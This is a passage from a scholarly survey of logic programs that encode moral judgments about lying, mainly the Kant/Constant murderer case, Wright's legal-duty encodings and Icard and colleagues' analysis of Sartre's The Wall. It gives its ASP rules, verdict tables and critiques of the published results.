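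If telling the murderer the truth leads to murder, murder is the worst consequence of telling it. The default ranking makes murder worse than the lie, so the murderer does not deserve the truth and "I" lie. There is no tie, because whether someone deserves the truth does not depend on which principle applies. If "I" do not know where the friend is, an honest answer does not lead to murder, so the programmer leaves out that consequence and the default applies. Ganascia describes the result as a duty to say everything one knows and no more.

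He claims that lying is the program's only answer "even if it is not explicitly specified" that lying is better than denouncing someone. This is literally true, because the program does not contain the fact `better(lie(P), murder)`. But the solver needs `worse(murder, lie(i, Q))` to reach that answer, and it derives this from the rule that makes murder worse than anything not exempted. The same ranking also makes lying worse than murder, so the two are tied, but the rule for `undeserving` uses only the relation in which murder is worse.

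Changing the ranking shows how much depends on this:

| Ranking | Aristotelian program | Constant's program |
|---|---|---|
| default: each is worse than the other | half truth, half lie | lie |
| lie better than murder | lie | lie |
| murder better than lie | still half and half; truth if only the two answers are compared | truth |

Ganascia's rule for worst consequences guards against such ties with the condition `not worse(C, D)`. Adding the same kind of condition to the definition of "not deserving" reverses the verdict:

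```
undeserving(Q) ← worst(truth(i, Q), C), worse(C, lie(i, Q)),
                 not worse(lie(i, Q), C).
```

Under the default ranking, the murderer now deserves the truth. To restore lying as the result, the programmer has to add the preference that Constant's program was supposed to make unnecessary.

Ganascia describes the specific principle as one under which you "don't have to" tell the truth to the undeserving, but the program makes the lie the only possible answer. Constant argues only that the householder does not owe the murderer the truth. A rule that allowed either the truth or the lie whenever `undeserving(Q)` holds would match Constant's argument more closely.

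### Desert, rights and outcomes

Constant's text gives some support for looking at consequences. He denies that anyone has a right to a truth that harms others, so the householder has to know what the truth would do. The exception therefore need not depend on the questioner's character. A child who would innocently repeat the answer to the murderer has no right to it, and a murderer who asks the time may well have a right to the correct time. Ganascia's rule can treat the child in the same way, but it cannot distinguish the murderer's question about the time from his question about his intended victim, because `truth(i, Q)` does not record what the truth is about. The programmer would have to change the consequences for each question.

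But Constant does not compare the harm with the badness of a lie, so his principle and the program can disagree in ordinary cases. Suppose an employer asks whether a colleague was late, and the true answer will cost the colleague a small bonus. Taken literally, Constant's principle removes the employer's right to the truth because the truth harms someone else. In the program, the employer still deserves the truth unless the programmer has ranked losing a bonus as worse than lying.

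Constant's exception and Ganascia's rule also differ in whose harm counts. A patient may ask for a diagnosis that will severely distress only the patient. Constant's exception covers only harm to others, so the patient keeps the right to know. Ganascia's rule also covers harm to the patient, who therefore does not deserve the truth if the distress is worse than a lie.

Still, the rule only partly compares outcomes, because it includes the worst consequence of telling the truth but counts only the lie itself, not its consequences. In Kant's example, the friend has slipped out and the lie sends the murderer after him. If the programmer adds this consequence, both answers lead to murder, but the program still requires the lie. This result fits badly with choosing the better outcome, but it fits the idea that the murderer has no right to the truth, since he lacks that right whether or not the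 lie works.

A more literal encoding of Constant's sentence needs no ranking:

```
undeserving(Q) ← consequence(truth(i, Q), C), harms(C, R), R ≠ Q.
```

In this version, a person does not deserve a truth that harms anyone else. Given the fact that the murder harms the friend, the rule yields the lie whether or not murder is worse than lying, so Ganascia's claim would be true of this version. But any harm to others, however slight, now cancels the right to the truth. A programmer could add a threshold of seriousness, but Constant does not give one.

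Constant would have had reason to resist a ranking, because he wanted his definition to leave nothing arbitrary. If whether someone deserves the truth depends on `worse`, two householders with different values can disagree about the same murderer. In 2026, Ganascia and his later co-authors separated desert from consequences, with one exception for people who do not deserve the truth and another for truths with worse consequences. Icard and colleagues distinguish Constant's position from consequentialism.

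### The revisions of 2012 and 2015

Ganascia returned to the tie in a paper for Konieczny and Meyer's *Workshop on Belief change, Non-monotonic reasoning and Conflict Resolution* (2012). One of his targets was standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, which cannot represent a dilemma consistently. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, its axioms include

O(p) ∧ O(q) → O(p ∧ q) and ¬O(⊥),

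where ⊥ is a contradiction. An agent obliged both to lie and not to lie would be obliged to do both at once, which the second axiom rules out.

The 2012 paper models an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions instead of using ASP, and keeps incompatible intentions in separate sets. When someone asks a question, the rules of behaviour produce both lying and not lying as possible intentions, and under a further rule, not lying leads to a murder. The method finds the largest sets of intentions and consequences that contain no conflict, here {lie} and {not lie, murder}. Ganascia argues that each set on its own satisfies the axioms of deontic logic, with "intended" in place of "obligatory". The agent's values then determine which set's worst consequence is less bad.

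One set is worse than another if it contains an item that is worse than at least one item in the other set and either worse than or not comparable with each of the rest. Ganascia tries three sets of values, and the definition confirms two of his results.

| Values | Reported choice | Choice by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| lying is worse than not lying | truth | truth |
| the same, and murder is worse than no murder | tie | truth |
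| murder is worse than lying, which is worse than not lying | lie | lie |

In the middle case, the added value compares murder with its absence, but the set {lie} does not include the absence of murder. Lying is still worse than not lying, and it is not comparable with murder, so {lie} remains the worse set. Adding a rule that lying prevents the murder would make each set worse than the other, as in the mutual ranking of 2007.

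Another example in the paper concerns table manners. A host serves crab, which guests can eat only with their fingers, and refusing it would hurt the host. The agent refuses the crab if the only value is that eating with one's fingers is bad, but eats it if hurting the host is worse. Ganascia then replaces the rule about fingers with a personal commitment, perhaps a religious one, not to eat crab. If breaking that commitment is worse than hurting the host, the agent refuses again, even though the conflict has the same structure, because the values rather than the form of the rules determine the outcome.

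Ganascia considered giving the rules fixed priorities instead, but objected that no rule allows lying, so there is no such rule to prioritise. One of the rules of behaviour in his own encoding does propose the lie, which undermines this objection. A better objection is that a fixed priority for that rule would favour lying even when the truth harms nobody.

In a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015), Ganascia repeats this method and revises the ASP program. He had called the program Aristotelian, but now describes it as consequentialist and even as a case of utilitarian ethics, although it never adds up benefits and harms. His 2012 paper had noted that utilitarianism would require numerical values and sums.

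The new ranking treats lying and murder as equally bad unless the programmer adds a preference, so neither is worse than the other. Consequences now depend on the situation, so telling the truth can lead to murder in one situation and not in others. The program also compares only acts that would achieve one of the person's current goals, so eating and other people's lies no longer affect the verdict. Finally, it judges acts as good or evil before it judges them as just or unjust:

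```
evil(A) ← option(A), option(B), A ≠ B,
          consequence(A, C), worst(B, D), not worse(D, C).
good(A) ← option(A), option(B), A ≠ B,
          worst(A, C), consequence(B, D), not worse(C, D).
```

unjust(A) ← evil(A), not just(A).
just(A) ← good(A), not unjust(A).
just(A) ← not evil(A).
```

When lying and murder are equally bad, both answers are good and evil at once. Ganascia identifies this combination as an ethical dilemma, and the program splits into alternatives only in this case. He reports exactly four answer sets, two with the truth and two with the lie, which is correct for the printed program. "I" and Paul each have two possible answers, making four combinations, because a truthful answer from either would lead to murder. Peter's would not, so he tells the truth in every answer set. Adding the fact `worse(murder, lie(i))` leaves two answer sets. "I" lie in both, but Paul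 can still lie or tell the truth because the fact covers only the lie told by "I".

The revision corrects two faults of the 2007 program. If the programmer makes the householder's lie worse than murder, the agent "I" now tells the truth. If two answers are equally harmless, the solver chooses either one, whereas the old program derived both and then had no answer set.

But the revised program can also choose acts that lead to murder when a harmless lie is available, although Ganascia says he has proved that it always chooses acts with the least bad consequences, for any consistent ranking. Suppose murder is worse than any lie, and "I" have four possible answers. "He is upstairs" and "he is in the bedroom" are true and lead to murder, while "he is at the market" and "he has left town" are harmless lies. Each lie is evil because the other lie is no worse. Each truth is good because the other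 truth leads to the same murder. All four answers are therefore both good and evil, and the solver returns an answer set for each, including the two that lead to murder. The 2007 program, with its added preference, permits only the lies.

One further constraint removes the two truthful answers:

```
← act(A), option(B), worst(A, C), worst(B, D), worse(C, D).
```

It rules out any act whose worst consequence is worse than that of another available act. It rules out neither of the two lies, and the original tie remains when lying and murder are equally bad.

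## Truthfulness and helping others encoded as conflicting duties

The programmer gives each of Ganascia's programs a requirement of trust, a ranking of harms, or a rule about who deserves the truth, and the program uses it to decide whether to lie to the murderer. Ava Thomas Wright, a philosopher with a law degree, thinks programmers should not decide such conflicts. In the 2018 thesis *Rightful Machines*, the solver lists the consistent ways to resolve a conflict between duties, along with the exceptions each one requires. A court or legislature then chooses one, and the programmer writes that choice into the rules.

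### Duties of right and duties of virtue

Kant divides moral duties into duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. A duty of right concerns only outward conduct, so someone who fulfils a contract purely for fear of a lawsuit has fully met the legal duty, whereas the ethical duty to keep promises also requires acting for the right reason. In a 2022 chapter, also called *Rightful Machines*, Wright argues that machines should start with duties of right because these require no particular motive and the law specifies them fairly precisely. It is much easier to work out what a statute on helping at the scene of a car accident requires than what a general duty to help others does.

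Duties of right also take priority. Kant thinks that people would disagree about their rights even if they all tried to act ethically, and that no individual has the authority to impose an answer on the rest. Only public laws that everyone could consent to can settle these disputes, so anyone who overrides such a law because of a private ethical judgment acts wrongly.

Kant also claims that duties cannot conflict, because two opposite actions cannot both be necessary. Wright thinks this is false as a description of actual law. For example, one law may require drivers to stop at stop signs while another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency may then put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright instead reads Kant's claim as a demand on public authorities. Nobody could consent to the enforcement of contradictory duties, so legislatures and courts must make enforceable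 duties consistent.

The usual deontic logics do not meet this demand. Standard deontic logic cannot represent conflicting duties, as Ganascia also complained. Without the axiom that rules them out, two conflicting duties combine into an obligation to do something contradictory. Since a contradiction implies everything, every action then becomes obligatory. Some weaker logics avoid this by restricting what follows from conflicting obligations. Wright objects that both obligations then stay in force and nobody has to revise either.

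### A minor who kills

Wright borrows a simple example from the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón. One law requires courts to punish killers, another forbids them to punish minors, and a minor has killed someone. With `k` for killer, `m` for minor and `p` for punishment, a natural first attempt is:

```
k.   m.
p ← k, not m.
¬p ← m, not k.
```

Each law makes an exception for the people covered by the other. Both exceptions apply here, so the only answer set is `{k, m}`, which avoids the conflict without deciding between the laws. A second attempt replaces these exceptions with unspecified ones, `not q1` in the first law and `not q2` in the second. No rule yields `q1` or `q2`, so the solver derives both `p` and `¬p`, and the program has no answer set.

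The version that Wright adopts in the thesis, and again in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* (2023), gives each exception a rule of its own:

```
k.   m.   a.
p ← k, not q1.        ¬p ← m, not q2.
q1 ← a, not p.        q2 ← a, not ¬p.
```

The fact `a` means that there is an action to judge. Each law either takes effect or has an exception, just as `happy` and `sad` excluded each other in the earlier example. The two laws cannot both take effect, so there are three answer sets. One contains `p` and `q2`, so the court punishes the minor and the law protecting minors has an exception. Another contains `¬p` and `q1`, so the court does not punish the minor and the law on killers has an exception. The third contains `q1` and `q2`, so both laws have exceptions and it is undecided whether the court punishes the minor.

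Wright removes the undecided answer set because the purpose of law, on Kant's account, is to settle disputes:

```
ruling ← p.
ruling ← ¬p.
← not ruling.
```

The 2023 paper then requires someone to choose exactly one of the two remaining answer sets. Keeping only what the two sets have in common would leave the question of punishment open.

Wright shows how a selection becomes law with a shooting that meets the definitions of both murder and self-defence. One answer set forbids the shooting and the other permits it. Criminal law already treats self-defence as a justification, so the programmer adds a firm exception to the rule against murder:

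```
ob(not_shoot) ← murder, not q1, not q11.
q1 ← act, not ob(not_shoot).
q11 ← self_defence.
```

Here `ob` means "obligatory". The solver can include or omit `q1`, but it must derive `q11` whenever there is self-defence. This leaves a single answer set, in which the shooting is permissible. The general exception `q1` stays in the rule in case another conflict arises. One soon arises in the thesis, when Wright changes the story so that the killer did not retreat but was legally insane. Self-defence no longer applies, but a rule excusing the insane conflicts with the rule against murder, so there are two answer sets again until someone adds an exception for insanity.

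### Wright's criticism of Ganascia

In the thesis, Wright calls Ganascia's 2007 programs a "flawed attempt" to encode the dispute between Kant and Constant. Wright's main criticism is that Ganascia mixes ethical principles with law-like rules and then uses the solver to resolve the conflict "more or less arbitrarily". Because Kant's essay concerns a duty of right, Wright thinks the distinction between ethical principles and law-like rules decides the case, and that a program without it cannot represent the dispute.

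Wright prefers Ganascia's program for Constant to the other two. It states a general duty and defines the exception separately, which is also how Wright encodes laws. But Wright notes that the program never permits telling the murderer the truth. Wright's own encoding has one rule that permits lying and another that requires it.

However, Wright misreports one of Ganascia's results. He quotes a version of the Aristotelian program in which lying is worse than anything except murder, and says that all its answer sets require the agent to tell the truth. In that program, telling the truth leads to a murder, which is worse than lying, so the agent should lie, as Ganascia reports for the same preference in the conference version. The mistake does not affect Wright's main criticism, which would apply whichever answer the program gave.

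### Truthfulness against philanthropy

Wright's case is a witness who lies under oath about someone's whereabouts to protect that person from harm. "Philanthropy" is Kant's word for the motive of helping others. In shortened notation, with `pe` for "permissible", the rules are:

```
ob(truth) ← testimony, not q1.       q1 ← act, not ob(truth).
pe(lie) ← philanthropy, not q2.      q2 ← act, not pe(lie).
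ob(lie) ← philanthropy, not q3.      q3 ← act, not ob(lie).
```

testimony ← intentional, statement, material, under_oath.
philanthropy ← prevents_harm.

pe(lie) ← ob(lie).
← ob(truth), pe(lie).
ruling ← ob(truth).
ruling ← pe(lie).
← not ruling.
```

The programmer encodes as facts that the witness is under oath, that the statement is intentional and material, that it is a lie, and that it prevents harm. Unlike Ganascia's agent, which chooses how to answer, this witness has already lied, and the solver evaluates the lie. An answer set in which telling the truth is obligatory therefore describes a witness who has violated a duty.

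Any of the three duties and permissions may have an exception, which gives eight combinations:

| Exceptions | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | truth obligatory, lying obligatory and permitted | contradiction |
| q1 | lying obligatory and permitted | kept |
| q2 | truth and lying both obligatory | contradiction |
| q3 | truth obligatory, lying permitted | contradiction |
| q1, q2 | lying obligatory but not permitted | contradiction |
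| q1, q3 | lying permitted but not obligatory | kept |
| q2, q3 | truth obligatory | kept |
| all three | nothing | removed, because there is no ruling |

Wright reports the same three answer sets. They match the possible answers to Kant's two questions, whether the householder may lie and whether he must.

So far, the exceptions are only labels. `q1` means that the duty of truthfulness did not take effect, without saying why. Wright next replaces these labels with possible reasons:

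```
perjury ← testimony, lied.

ob(truth) ← testimony, not q11.      q11 ← philanthropy, lied, not ob(truth).
pe(lie) ← philanthropy, not q21.     q21 ← perjury, not pe(lie).
ob(lie) ← philanthropy, not q31.     q31 ← perjury, not ob(lie).
```

There are still three answer sets, but each now contains an issue that a court could rule on. Either truthfulness has an exception for lies that help people, or the rules about helping people have an exception for perjury.

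If the court decides that helping someone never excuses perjury, the programmer deletes `not pe(lie)` and `not ob(lie)` from the rules for `q21` and `q31`, so that perjury always triggers both exceptions. Only the answer set with `ob(truth)` then remains, as Wright reports.

That result also depends on the constraint `← not ruling`, which requires a ruling. The duty of truthfulness still has its possible exception, `q11`, so without the constraint there would be a second answer set in which the witness has no duty to tell the truth and no permission to lie. Since the court has blocked both rules that could justify the lie, only the duty of truthfulness can produce a ruling, and the constraint forces it to take effect.

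Wright thinks Kant would have used a simpler rule:

```
ob(truth) ← testimony.
```

This duty has no exceptions, so the solver must make exceptions to the other two rules and again returns one answer set. It would still return one answer set without the ruling constraint. The strict rule is also closer to Kant's view, which allows no exceptions.

### The murderer without an oath

Wright admits that Kant would not have needed most of this program. Helping others is a duty of virtue, so the case contains only one duty of right and no legal conflict. The encoding treats philanthropy as if it could also be a legal duty, mainly to demonstrate the method. It uses the same `ob` for both kinds of duty, so the solver does not derive the priority of right, which comes from the court's decision or from the strict rule.

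The householder at the door differs from the witness in a more important way, because nobody has put him under oath. Deleting the fact `under_oath` changes the answers:

| Rules | Witness under oath | Householder at the door |
|---|---|---|
| all three defeasible | truth obligatory, lying obligatory, or lying permitted | lying obligatory or lying permitted |
| court rules out perjury | truth obligatory | lying obligatory or lying permitted |
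| truthfulness is the only legal duty | truth obligatory | no answer set |

The encoding therefore gives Kant's verdict on the perjurer but not on the householder. In the householder's case, the program has no answer set because no rule produces a ruling. For Kant, an action that violates no duty of right is legally permissible, so the programmer would need to add a rule that makes the lie legally permissible. The householder might still violate a duty of virtue, such as the duty of truthfulness that Kant thinks speakers owe to themselves, but the program does not include such duties.

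Wright accepts this separation, and reads Kant as using Constant's example only as a starting point for defending a legal duty of truthfulness, without directly answering Constant's question. On this reading, the real issue is whether someone may commit perjury to protect an innocent person. Wright thinks intuition gives much less guidance there than in the case of the murderer.

The interpretation draws on Wood's *Kant and the right to lie* (2011). Wood argues that a "declaration" is a technical term for a statement that others are entitled to rely on, such as sworn evidence or a promise in a contract. Murderers who knock at the door cannot normally demand one, and a false answer to them is a "falsification", which violates nobody's rights. Kant said in a lecture that if an enemy seized him by the throat and demanded to know where his money was, hiding the truth would not be a lie in this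 legal sense.

This reading fits Kant's lecture better than his essay. In the essay, he applies his principle to the householder, whom he holds answerable in a civil court for the consequences of the lie. He also writes that a person who is unjustly forced to make a declaration and falsifies it does no wrong to whoever forced it, but still does wrong in general. Wood concedes that the example needs artificial features to illustrate Kant's point. The reading makes Kant's principle more plausible, but it also makes his most famous application of the principle a poor example.

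A programmer who wanted Kant's verdict at the door could extend the duty from testimony to any declaration that the speaker cannot avoid making:

```
ob(truth) ← declaration, unavoidable.
```

If the householder's answer counts as a declaration, he must tell the truth, and the solver makes exceptions to both rules about philanthropy. If it does not, he has no legal duty of truthfulness. Wood disagrees with Kant's critics about whether the answer is a declaration, so neither encoding can settle their dispute.

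### Who decides which duty gives way

In Wright's method, the solver can show that either truthfulness or philanthropy needs an exception, but a person still has to decide which. That decision is the hardest step, and it is what Kant and Constant were arguing about.

Wright agrees that someone must decide, but argues that it should be a legitimate public authority, not a programmer or logician, so the program has no automatic rule for resolving conflicts. Many systems give priority to the more specific rule, and so conclude that penguins do not fly although birds do. Wright thinks this would be a mistake in law. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. Giving priority to the specific rule would excuse a soldier whose killings were war crimes. Courts have their own complex rules about which laws take priority, and it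 is for them to interpret those rules.

The authority may also have more than one acceptable choice. Wright imagines a self-driving car that must either hit five people who are crossing a motorway illegally or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. Where manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, since they would pay less in damages for one death than for five. Where victims who were at fault cannot recover damages, manufacturers will program the car to continue. Wright considers either law enforceable in its own jurisdiction, as long as it respects basic rights and due process.

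But a car may have to act before a court can rule. For conflicts the law has not resolved, the thesis suggests falling back on a separate ethical system, and the 2022 chapter suggests minimizing violations of rights. Both suggestions bring back private ethical judgment, presumably the programmer's, where the law gives no answer. Wright's reply to the objection therefore works best for conflicts that a court has already considered.

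It also covers only the last of several choices. Wright's complaint about the choices built into Ganascia's programs applies here too, because someone had to decide that testimony requires an oath and that philanthropy could be a legal duty. If the programmer leaves out the two rules about philanthropy, the solver finds no conflict for a court to consider. Wright suggests extracting definitions from a database of existing law. That would help with perjury, which the law defines, but not with philanthropy, which Wright says is not a plausible legal duty at common law.

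Wright is also wary of defaults because they can leave two conflicting rules in the program indefinitely, with a preference elsewhere preventing the contradiction. Both the thesis and the 2022 chapter suggest that Kant's demand for consistency may fit better with AGM (a theory of belief revision named after Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson), which changes the rules themselves. The 2023 paper instead keeps ASP and uses the named exceptions to make each change explicit. In the perjury program, for example, even after the court has ruled, the duty of truthfulness still contains a possible exception for lies that help people. Revising the rule would have deleted that exception.

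## Sartre's The Wall: a lie that saves and a lie that kills

To represent Kant's example of a lie that turns out to be true, a program must keep the speaker's beliefs separate from the facts. Neither Wright's programs nor Ganascia's 2007 programs do this. Icard and colleagues did so in 2026 and tested five versions of moral theories on Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939), in which one lie protects a man and another gets him killed.

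During the Spanish Civil War, Falangists, members of a Spanish fascist movement, question the anarchist Pablo Ibbieta about his comrade Ramon Gris. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He says first that Ramon is in Madrid and then, under more pressure, that he is in the cemetery. Ramon has moved to the cemetery, where the Falangists find him and kill him. This two-step questioning is the paper's simplified version of Sartre's plot. The resemblance to Kant's example may be deliberate, since K. W. Sweeney, whom Icard and colleagues cite, argued in 1985 that Sartre based the story on the examples in Kant's reply to Constant.

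### Pablo's beliefs and the facts

The program contains two lists of statements, which the authors call belief bases. One holds Pablo's beliefs and the other holds the facts.

| | Pablo's beliefs | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Where Ramon is | family's house | cemetery |
| Places the Falangists would find credible | family's house, cemetery, Madrid | family's house, cemetery |
| Falangists are hostile to both men | yes | yes |
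| Falangists are murderers | yes | yes |

The facts do not list Madrid as credible, so under the closed-world assumption the Falangists will not believe that Ramon is there, although Pablo thinks they will.

Pablo's answers have the form `utter(p, q, N, inform(at(r, L)))`, which means that in round N of the conversation, Pablo (`p`) informs the Falangists (`q`) that Ramon (`r`) is at place L. `says(L)` abbreviates this below. When the Falangists ask their question, Pablo must either name exactly one of the three places or keep silent. If he expects them to leave for Madrid to check his story, he may also try to escape. He therefore has five possible decisions, each giving one answer set.

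Four causal rules determine most of what happens next:

```
check(L) ← credible(L), says(L).
kill ← at(L), check(L).
escaped ← evade, check(madrid).
harm(uncovered_lie) ← check(L), not at(L), not escaped.
```

The Falangists check any credible place Pablo names and kill Ramon if he is there. If he is not, they harm Pablo, unless he has used their trip to Madrid to escape. The killing follows automatically from the search, as though the killers had no choice.

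No event in these rules depends on itself, even indirectly, so each decision has exactly one outcome for a given list of facts or beliefs. Applying the rules to Pablo's beliefs gives the consequences he expects, and applying them to the facts gives the actual ones.

### Truths and lies told by mistake

The two belief bases also allow the solver to classify what Pablo says. With `at_p` for his beliefs and `at_env` for the facts, the rules are:

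```
honest(L)    ← says(L), at_p(L).
dishonest(L) ← says(L), not at_p(L).
true(L)      ← says(L), at_env(L).
false(L)     ← says(L), not at_env(L).
```

Combining honesty with truth gives four types of utterance:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | objective truth | erroneous truth |
| Dishonest | erroneous lie | objective lie |

"Madrid" is an objective lie, because it is false and Pablo does not believe it. "The cemetery" is an erroneous lie, because it is true but Pablo does not believe it. If he named the family's house, he would tell an erroneous truth. He cannot tell an objective truth, because his only belief about Ramon's location is wrong.

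Some would not call the cemetery answer a lie. In *Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission*, Icard (2019) contrasts a subjective view of lying, which he identifies with the traditional definition, with an objective view that also requires the statement to be false. In Kant's example of the friend who slips out, the statement counts as a lie only on the subjective view.

The program also departs from FIPA-ACL, a standard language for communication between software agents. Under that standard, an agent can inform another only of what it believes, so a lie is not a properly formed message. Icard and colleagues let a speaker assert anything and use the speaker's beliefs only to classify the assertion.

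### The consequences of each reply

The authors score each killing at −4 and each harm at −3. If a decision leads to *k* killings and *h* harms, its total utility is

U = −4*k* − 3*h*.

The program allows four reasons for harming Pablo: an uncovered lie, a statement that the Falangists do not find credible, a refusal to answer, and a failed escape. The paper prints only the rule for uncovered lies. The totals marked with an asterisk are based on the assumption that each of the other three reasons leads to one harm in the situation it names.

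| Decision | What Pablo expects | Total | What actually happens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| family's house | they find and kill Ramon | −4 | they miss Ramon and harm Pablo | −3 |
| cemetery | they miss Ramon and harm Pablo | −3 | they find and kill Ramon | −4 |
| Madrid, no escape attempt | they miss Ramon and harm Pablo | −3 | they disbelieve Pablo and harm him | −3* |
| Madrid and escape | they miss Ramon and Pablo gets away | 0 | they disbelieve Pablo, and he cannot get away | −3 or −6* |
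| silence | they harm Pablo for refusing | −3* | they harm Pablo for refusing | −3* |

The assumption about silence fits the authors' statement that naming Madrid and escaping is the only decision Pablo believes harmless. The total for a real escape attempt is uncertain because it depends on whether the Falangists harm Pablo only for his unbelievable answer or also for trying to escape. If both harms count, the failed escape scores worse than the lie that gets Ramon killed, because two harms to Pablo outweigh one death in the scoring.

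The name "uncovered lie" is also too narrow for its rule. The rule applies whenever the Falangists search a place and do not find Ramon there, so Pablo suffers the same harm for an honest mistake as for a lie.

### Rules for five theories

Deontologism, the authors' version of Kant's view, consists of two maxims without exceptions:

```
violated(maxim1) ← kill.
violated(maxim2) ← dishonest(L).
```

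The first maxim forbids enabling a killing, and the second forbids dishonesty. A decision is impermissible if it violates either maxim and permissible otherwise. The authors treat the maxim about killing as a test of the speaker's motive, so it covers only a killing that Pablo expects.

Both of Pablo's lies violate the maxim against dishonesty. Naming the family's house, the honest answer that Kant defended against Constant, is also impermissible, because Pablo expects the Falangists to find Ramon there and kill him. Icard and colleagues say they added the maxim about killing to show a tension between moral imperatives. Without that maxim, the program would permit the honest answer and forbid the lies, as Kant did.

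Principialism, their version of Constant's view, keeps the ban on enabling a killing but turns honesty into a default:

```
impermissible ← violated(P), not exception(P).
permissible ← not impermissible.
```

Here P is a principle. The two forms of principialism differ only in what counts as an exception to honesty. Local principialism excuses a lie if the other person does not deserve the truth, as when that person intends murder. The solver can check this by looking only at the decision Pablo makes. Counterfactual principialism instead compares the lie with the honest answer Pablo could have given, and excuses the lie if

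U(lie) > U(honest answer),

with both totals calculated from Pablo's beliefs.

Pablo expects a total of −4 from the honest answer and −3 from the cemetery lie, so counterfactual principialism excuses the lie. It also excuses the Madrid lie, whether or not he plans to escape. The cemetery result depends on a difference of one point. If Pablo expected the lie to lead to his own execution, and that counted as −4 like any other killing, the lie would be no better than the honest answer. It would then be impermissible, because the rule requires a strictly better total.

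Consequentialism permits a decision only if no available decision has a higher total. Expected consequentialism uses the totals Pablo expects, and actual consequentialism uses the totals for what really happens. Both versions compare a decision with every alternative, while counterfactual principialism compares it only with the honest answer.

Applying all five sets of rules to the original story gives these verdicts:

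| Decision | Deontologism | Local principialism | Counterfactual principialism | Expected consequentialism | Actual consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| family's house | no | no | no | no | yes |
| cemetery | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Madrid, no escape attempt | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Madrid and escape | no | yes | yes | yes | yes if −3, no if −6 |
| silence | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

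The verdicts on the two lies match those that Icard and colleagues report for the program. Their summary table differs only in showing that expected consequentialism permits both lies, on the assumption that Pablo has no better alternative, such as silence or escape. Once the program includes escape, the cemetery lie is no longer Pablo's best option.

Actual consequentialism gives the strangest verdict. It permits Pablo to reveal what he takes to be Ramon's hiding place, because the house is empty, but forbids the cemetery lie he tells to save Ramon. It is also the only theory here that treats the two lies differently because Ramon dies. The authors regard the cemetery lie as an instance of Kant's argument that liars are responsible for the consequences of their lies, but their deontologism does not include that argument. It forbids both lies only because they are dishonest, and would forbid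 the cemetery lie even if Ramon had stayed with his family.

With two belief bases, a programmer could encode Kant's argument directly:

```
answerable ← dishonest(L), kill_env.
```

Here `kill_env` means that a killing actually occurs. Under this rule, Pablo must answer for Ramon's death after the cemetery lie. If Ramon had been at the house and Pablo had honestly said so, Ramon would also have been killed, but Pablo would not have to answer for it because he had not been dishonest. This reproduces Kant's division of blame, but only because the programmer wrote it into the rule.

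### Whether Pablo may stay silent

Deontologism permits Pablo only to stay silent. If he says nothing, he asserts nothing dishonest and gives the Falangists no place to search, so he violates neither maxim. In the table, deontologism forbids all four types of utterance. The table leaves out silence, which is one of his choices in the program, so it makes his situation look like a dilemma with no permissible way out.

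Pablo expects the Falangists to harm him for refusing to answer, but this makes no difference because neither maxim concerns harm to the speaker. The dilemma returns only if he cannot refuse, as Kant stipulated for the householder. To model Kant's case, the programmer would have to remove silence from the list of choices, and the table's stipulation has the same effect.

The verdict also depends on how one reads the duty of honesty. In prose, Icard and colleagues describe it as a duty that "entails always stating what they believe to be true". Taken literally, that would require Pablo to tell the Falangists about the family's house rather than stay silent. The rule in the program is weaker and forbids only dishonest assertions. Kant's essay supports the weaker rule, since he requires truthfulness only in statements that one cannot avoid making.

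A stricter programmer could still count some silences as dishonest. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) treats withholding information as one of four categories of dishonesty, along with lies, bullshit and half-truths. If the maxim covered withholding, Pablo would again have no permissible decision.

The option of silence also weakens the case for the cemetery lie, because Pablo expects a total of −3 from either and could protect Ramon equally well without lying. Counterfactual principialism excuses the lie anyway, because it compares the lie only with the honest answer. A stricter version would excuse a lie only if it was better than every honest option, including silence. It would forbid the cemetery lie but still permit Pablo to name Madrid and escape.

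### When Madrid becomes credible

Icard and colleagues change the story in two ways to see where the theories diverge. Both alter only the belief bases and leave the rules unchanged, which supports their claim that the same program can handle new situations.

In one variant, the programmer adds the fact that the Falangists find Madrid credible. They then leave for Madrid, which gives Pablo time to escape. The paper reports that both forms of principialism still permit both lies, while expected consequentialism selects only the Madrid lie because it saves both men.

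This verdict is correct, but it does not depend on the new fact. Pablo already believed that the Falangists would find Madrid credible, and expected consequentialism uses only his beliefs. The authors report that it also singled out the Madrid lie with escape in the original story. The same reasoning applies to counterfactual principialism, which also relies on Pablo's expected totals.

The change does affect actual consequentialism. In the original story, answering honestly, staying silent and telling the Madrid lie without attempting escape all tie for the best actual total, −3. If Madrid is in fact a credible answer, Pablo can escape, and the total for telling the lie and attempting escape rises to 0. Actual consequentialism then permits only that decision, so Pablo may no longer stay silent or name the family's house.

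### When the questioner is a friend

In the other variant, the questioner is a good friend who is not "a murderer by nature" but has a private motive to kill Ramon. Pablo says that Ramon is in the cemetery. The encoding omits `murderer(q)` from the belief bases and is otherwise unchanged. According to the paper, local principialism now forbids the lie because the friend still has a right to the truth, while counterfactual principialism permits it because honesty would have worse consequences.

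The two forms of principialism diverge here, but local principialism becomes very demanding. Pablo may not lie, because no exception applies, and he may not answer honestly, because he still expects the friend to kill Ramon. He may only stay silent, so local principialism gives the same verdicts as deontologism, although it was supposed to relax Kant's ban on lying.

Constant wrote that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. The friend would use the truth to kill Ramon, so on this criterion Pablo does not owe it to him. Icard and colleagues nevertheless take the divergence to mark the boundary between Constant's criterion and one based on consequences. Their description of the exception also mentions murderous intent, which the friend has. The program forbids the lie only because it ties the exception to whether someone is labelled a murderer, not to what that person intends to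 do with the answer.

The description of the friend is not quite consistent either. The paper calls him "non-hostile" but removes only the facts about being a murderer, so the belief bases still describe him as hostile to both men. An exception based on hostility would still excuse the lie.

### How the verdicts changed after 2025

An earlier version of the program used hostility in just this way. In *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, a talk given in Grenoble in March 2025, Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia applied the same five theories to the same two lies but got different results.

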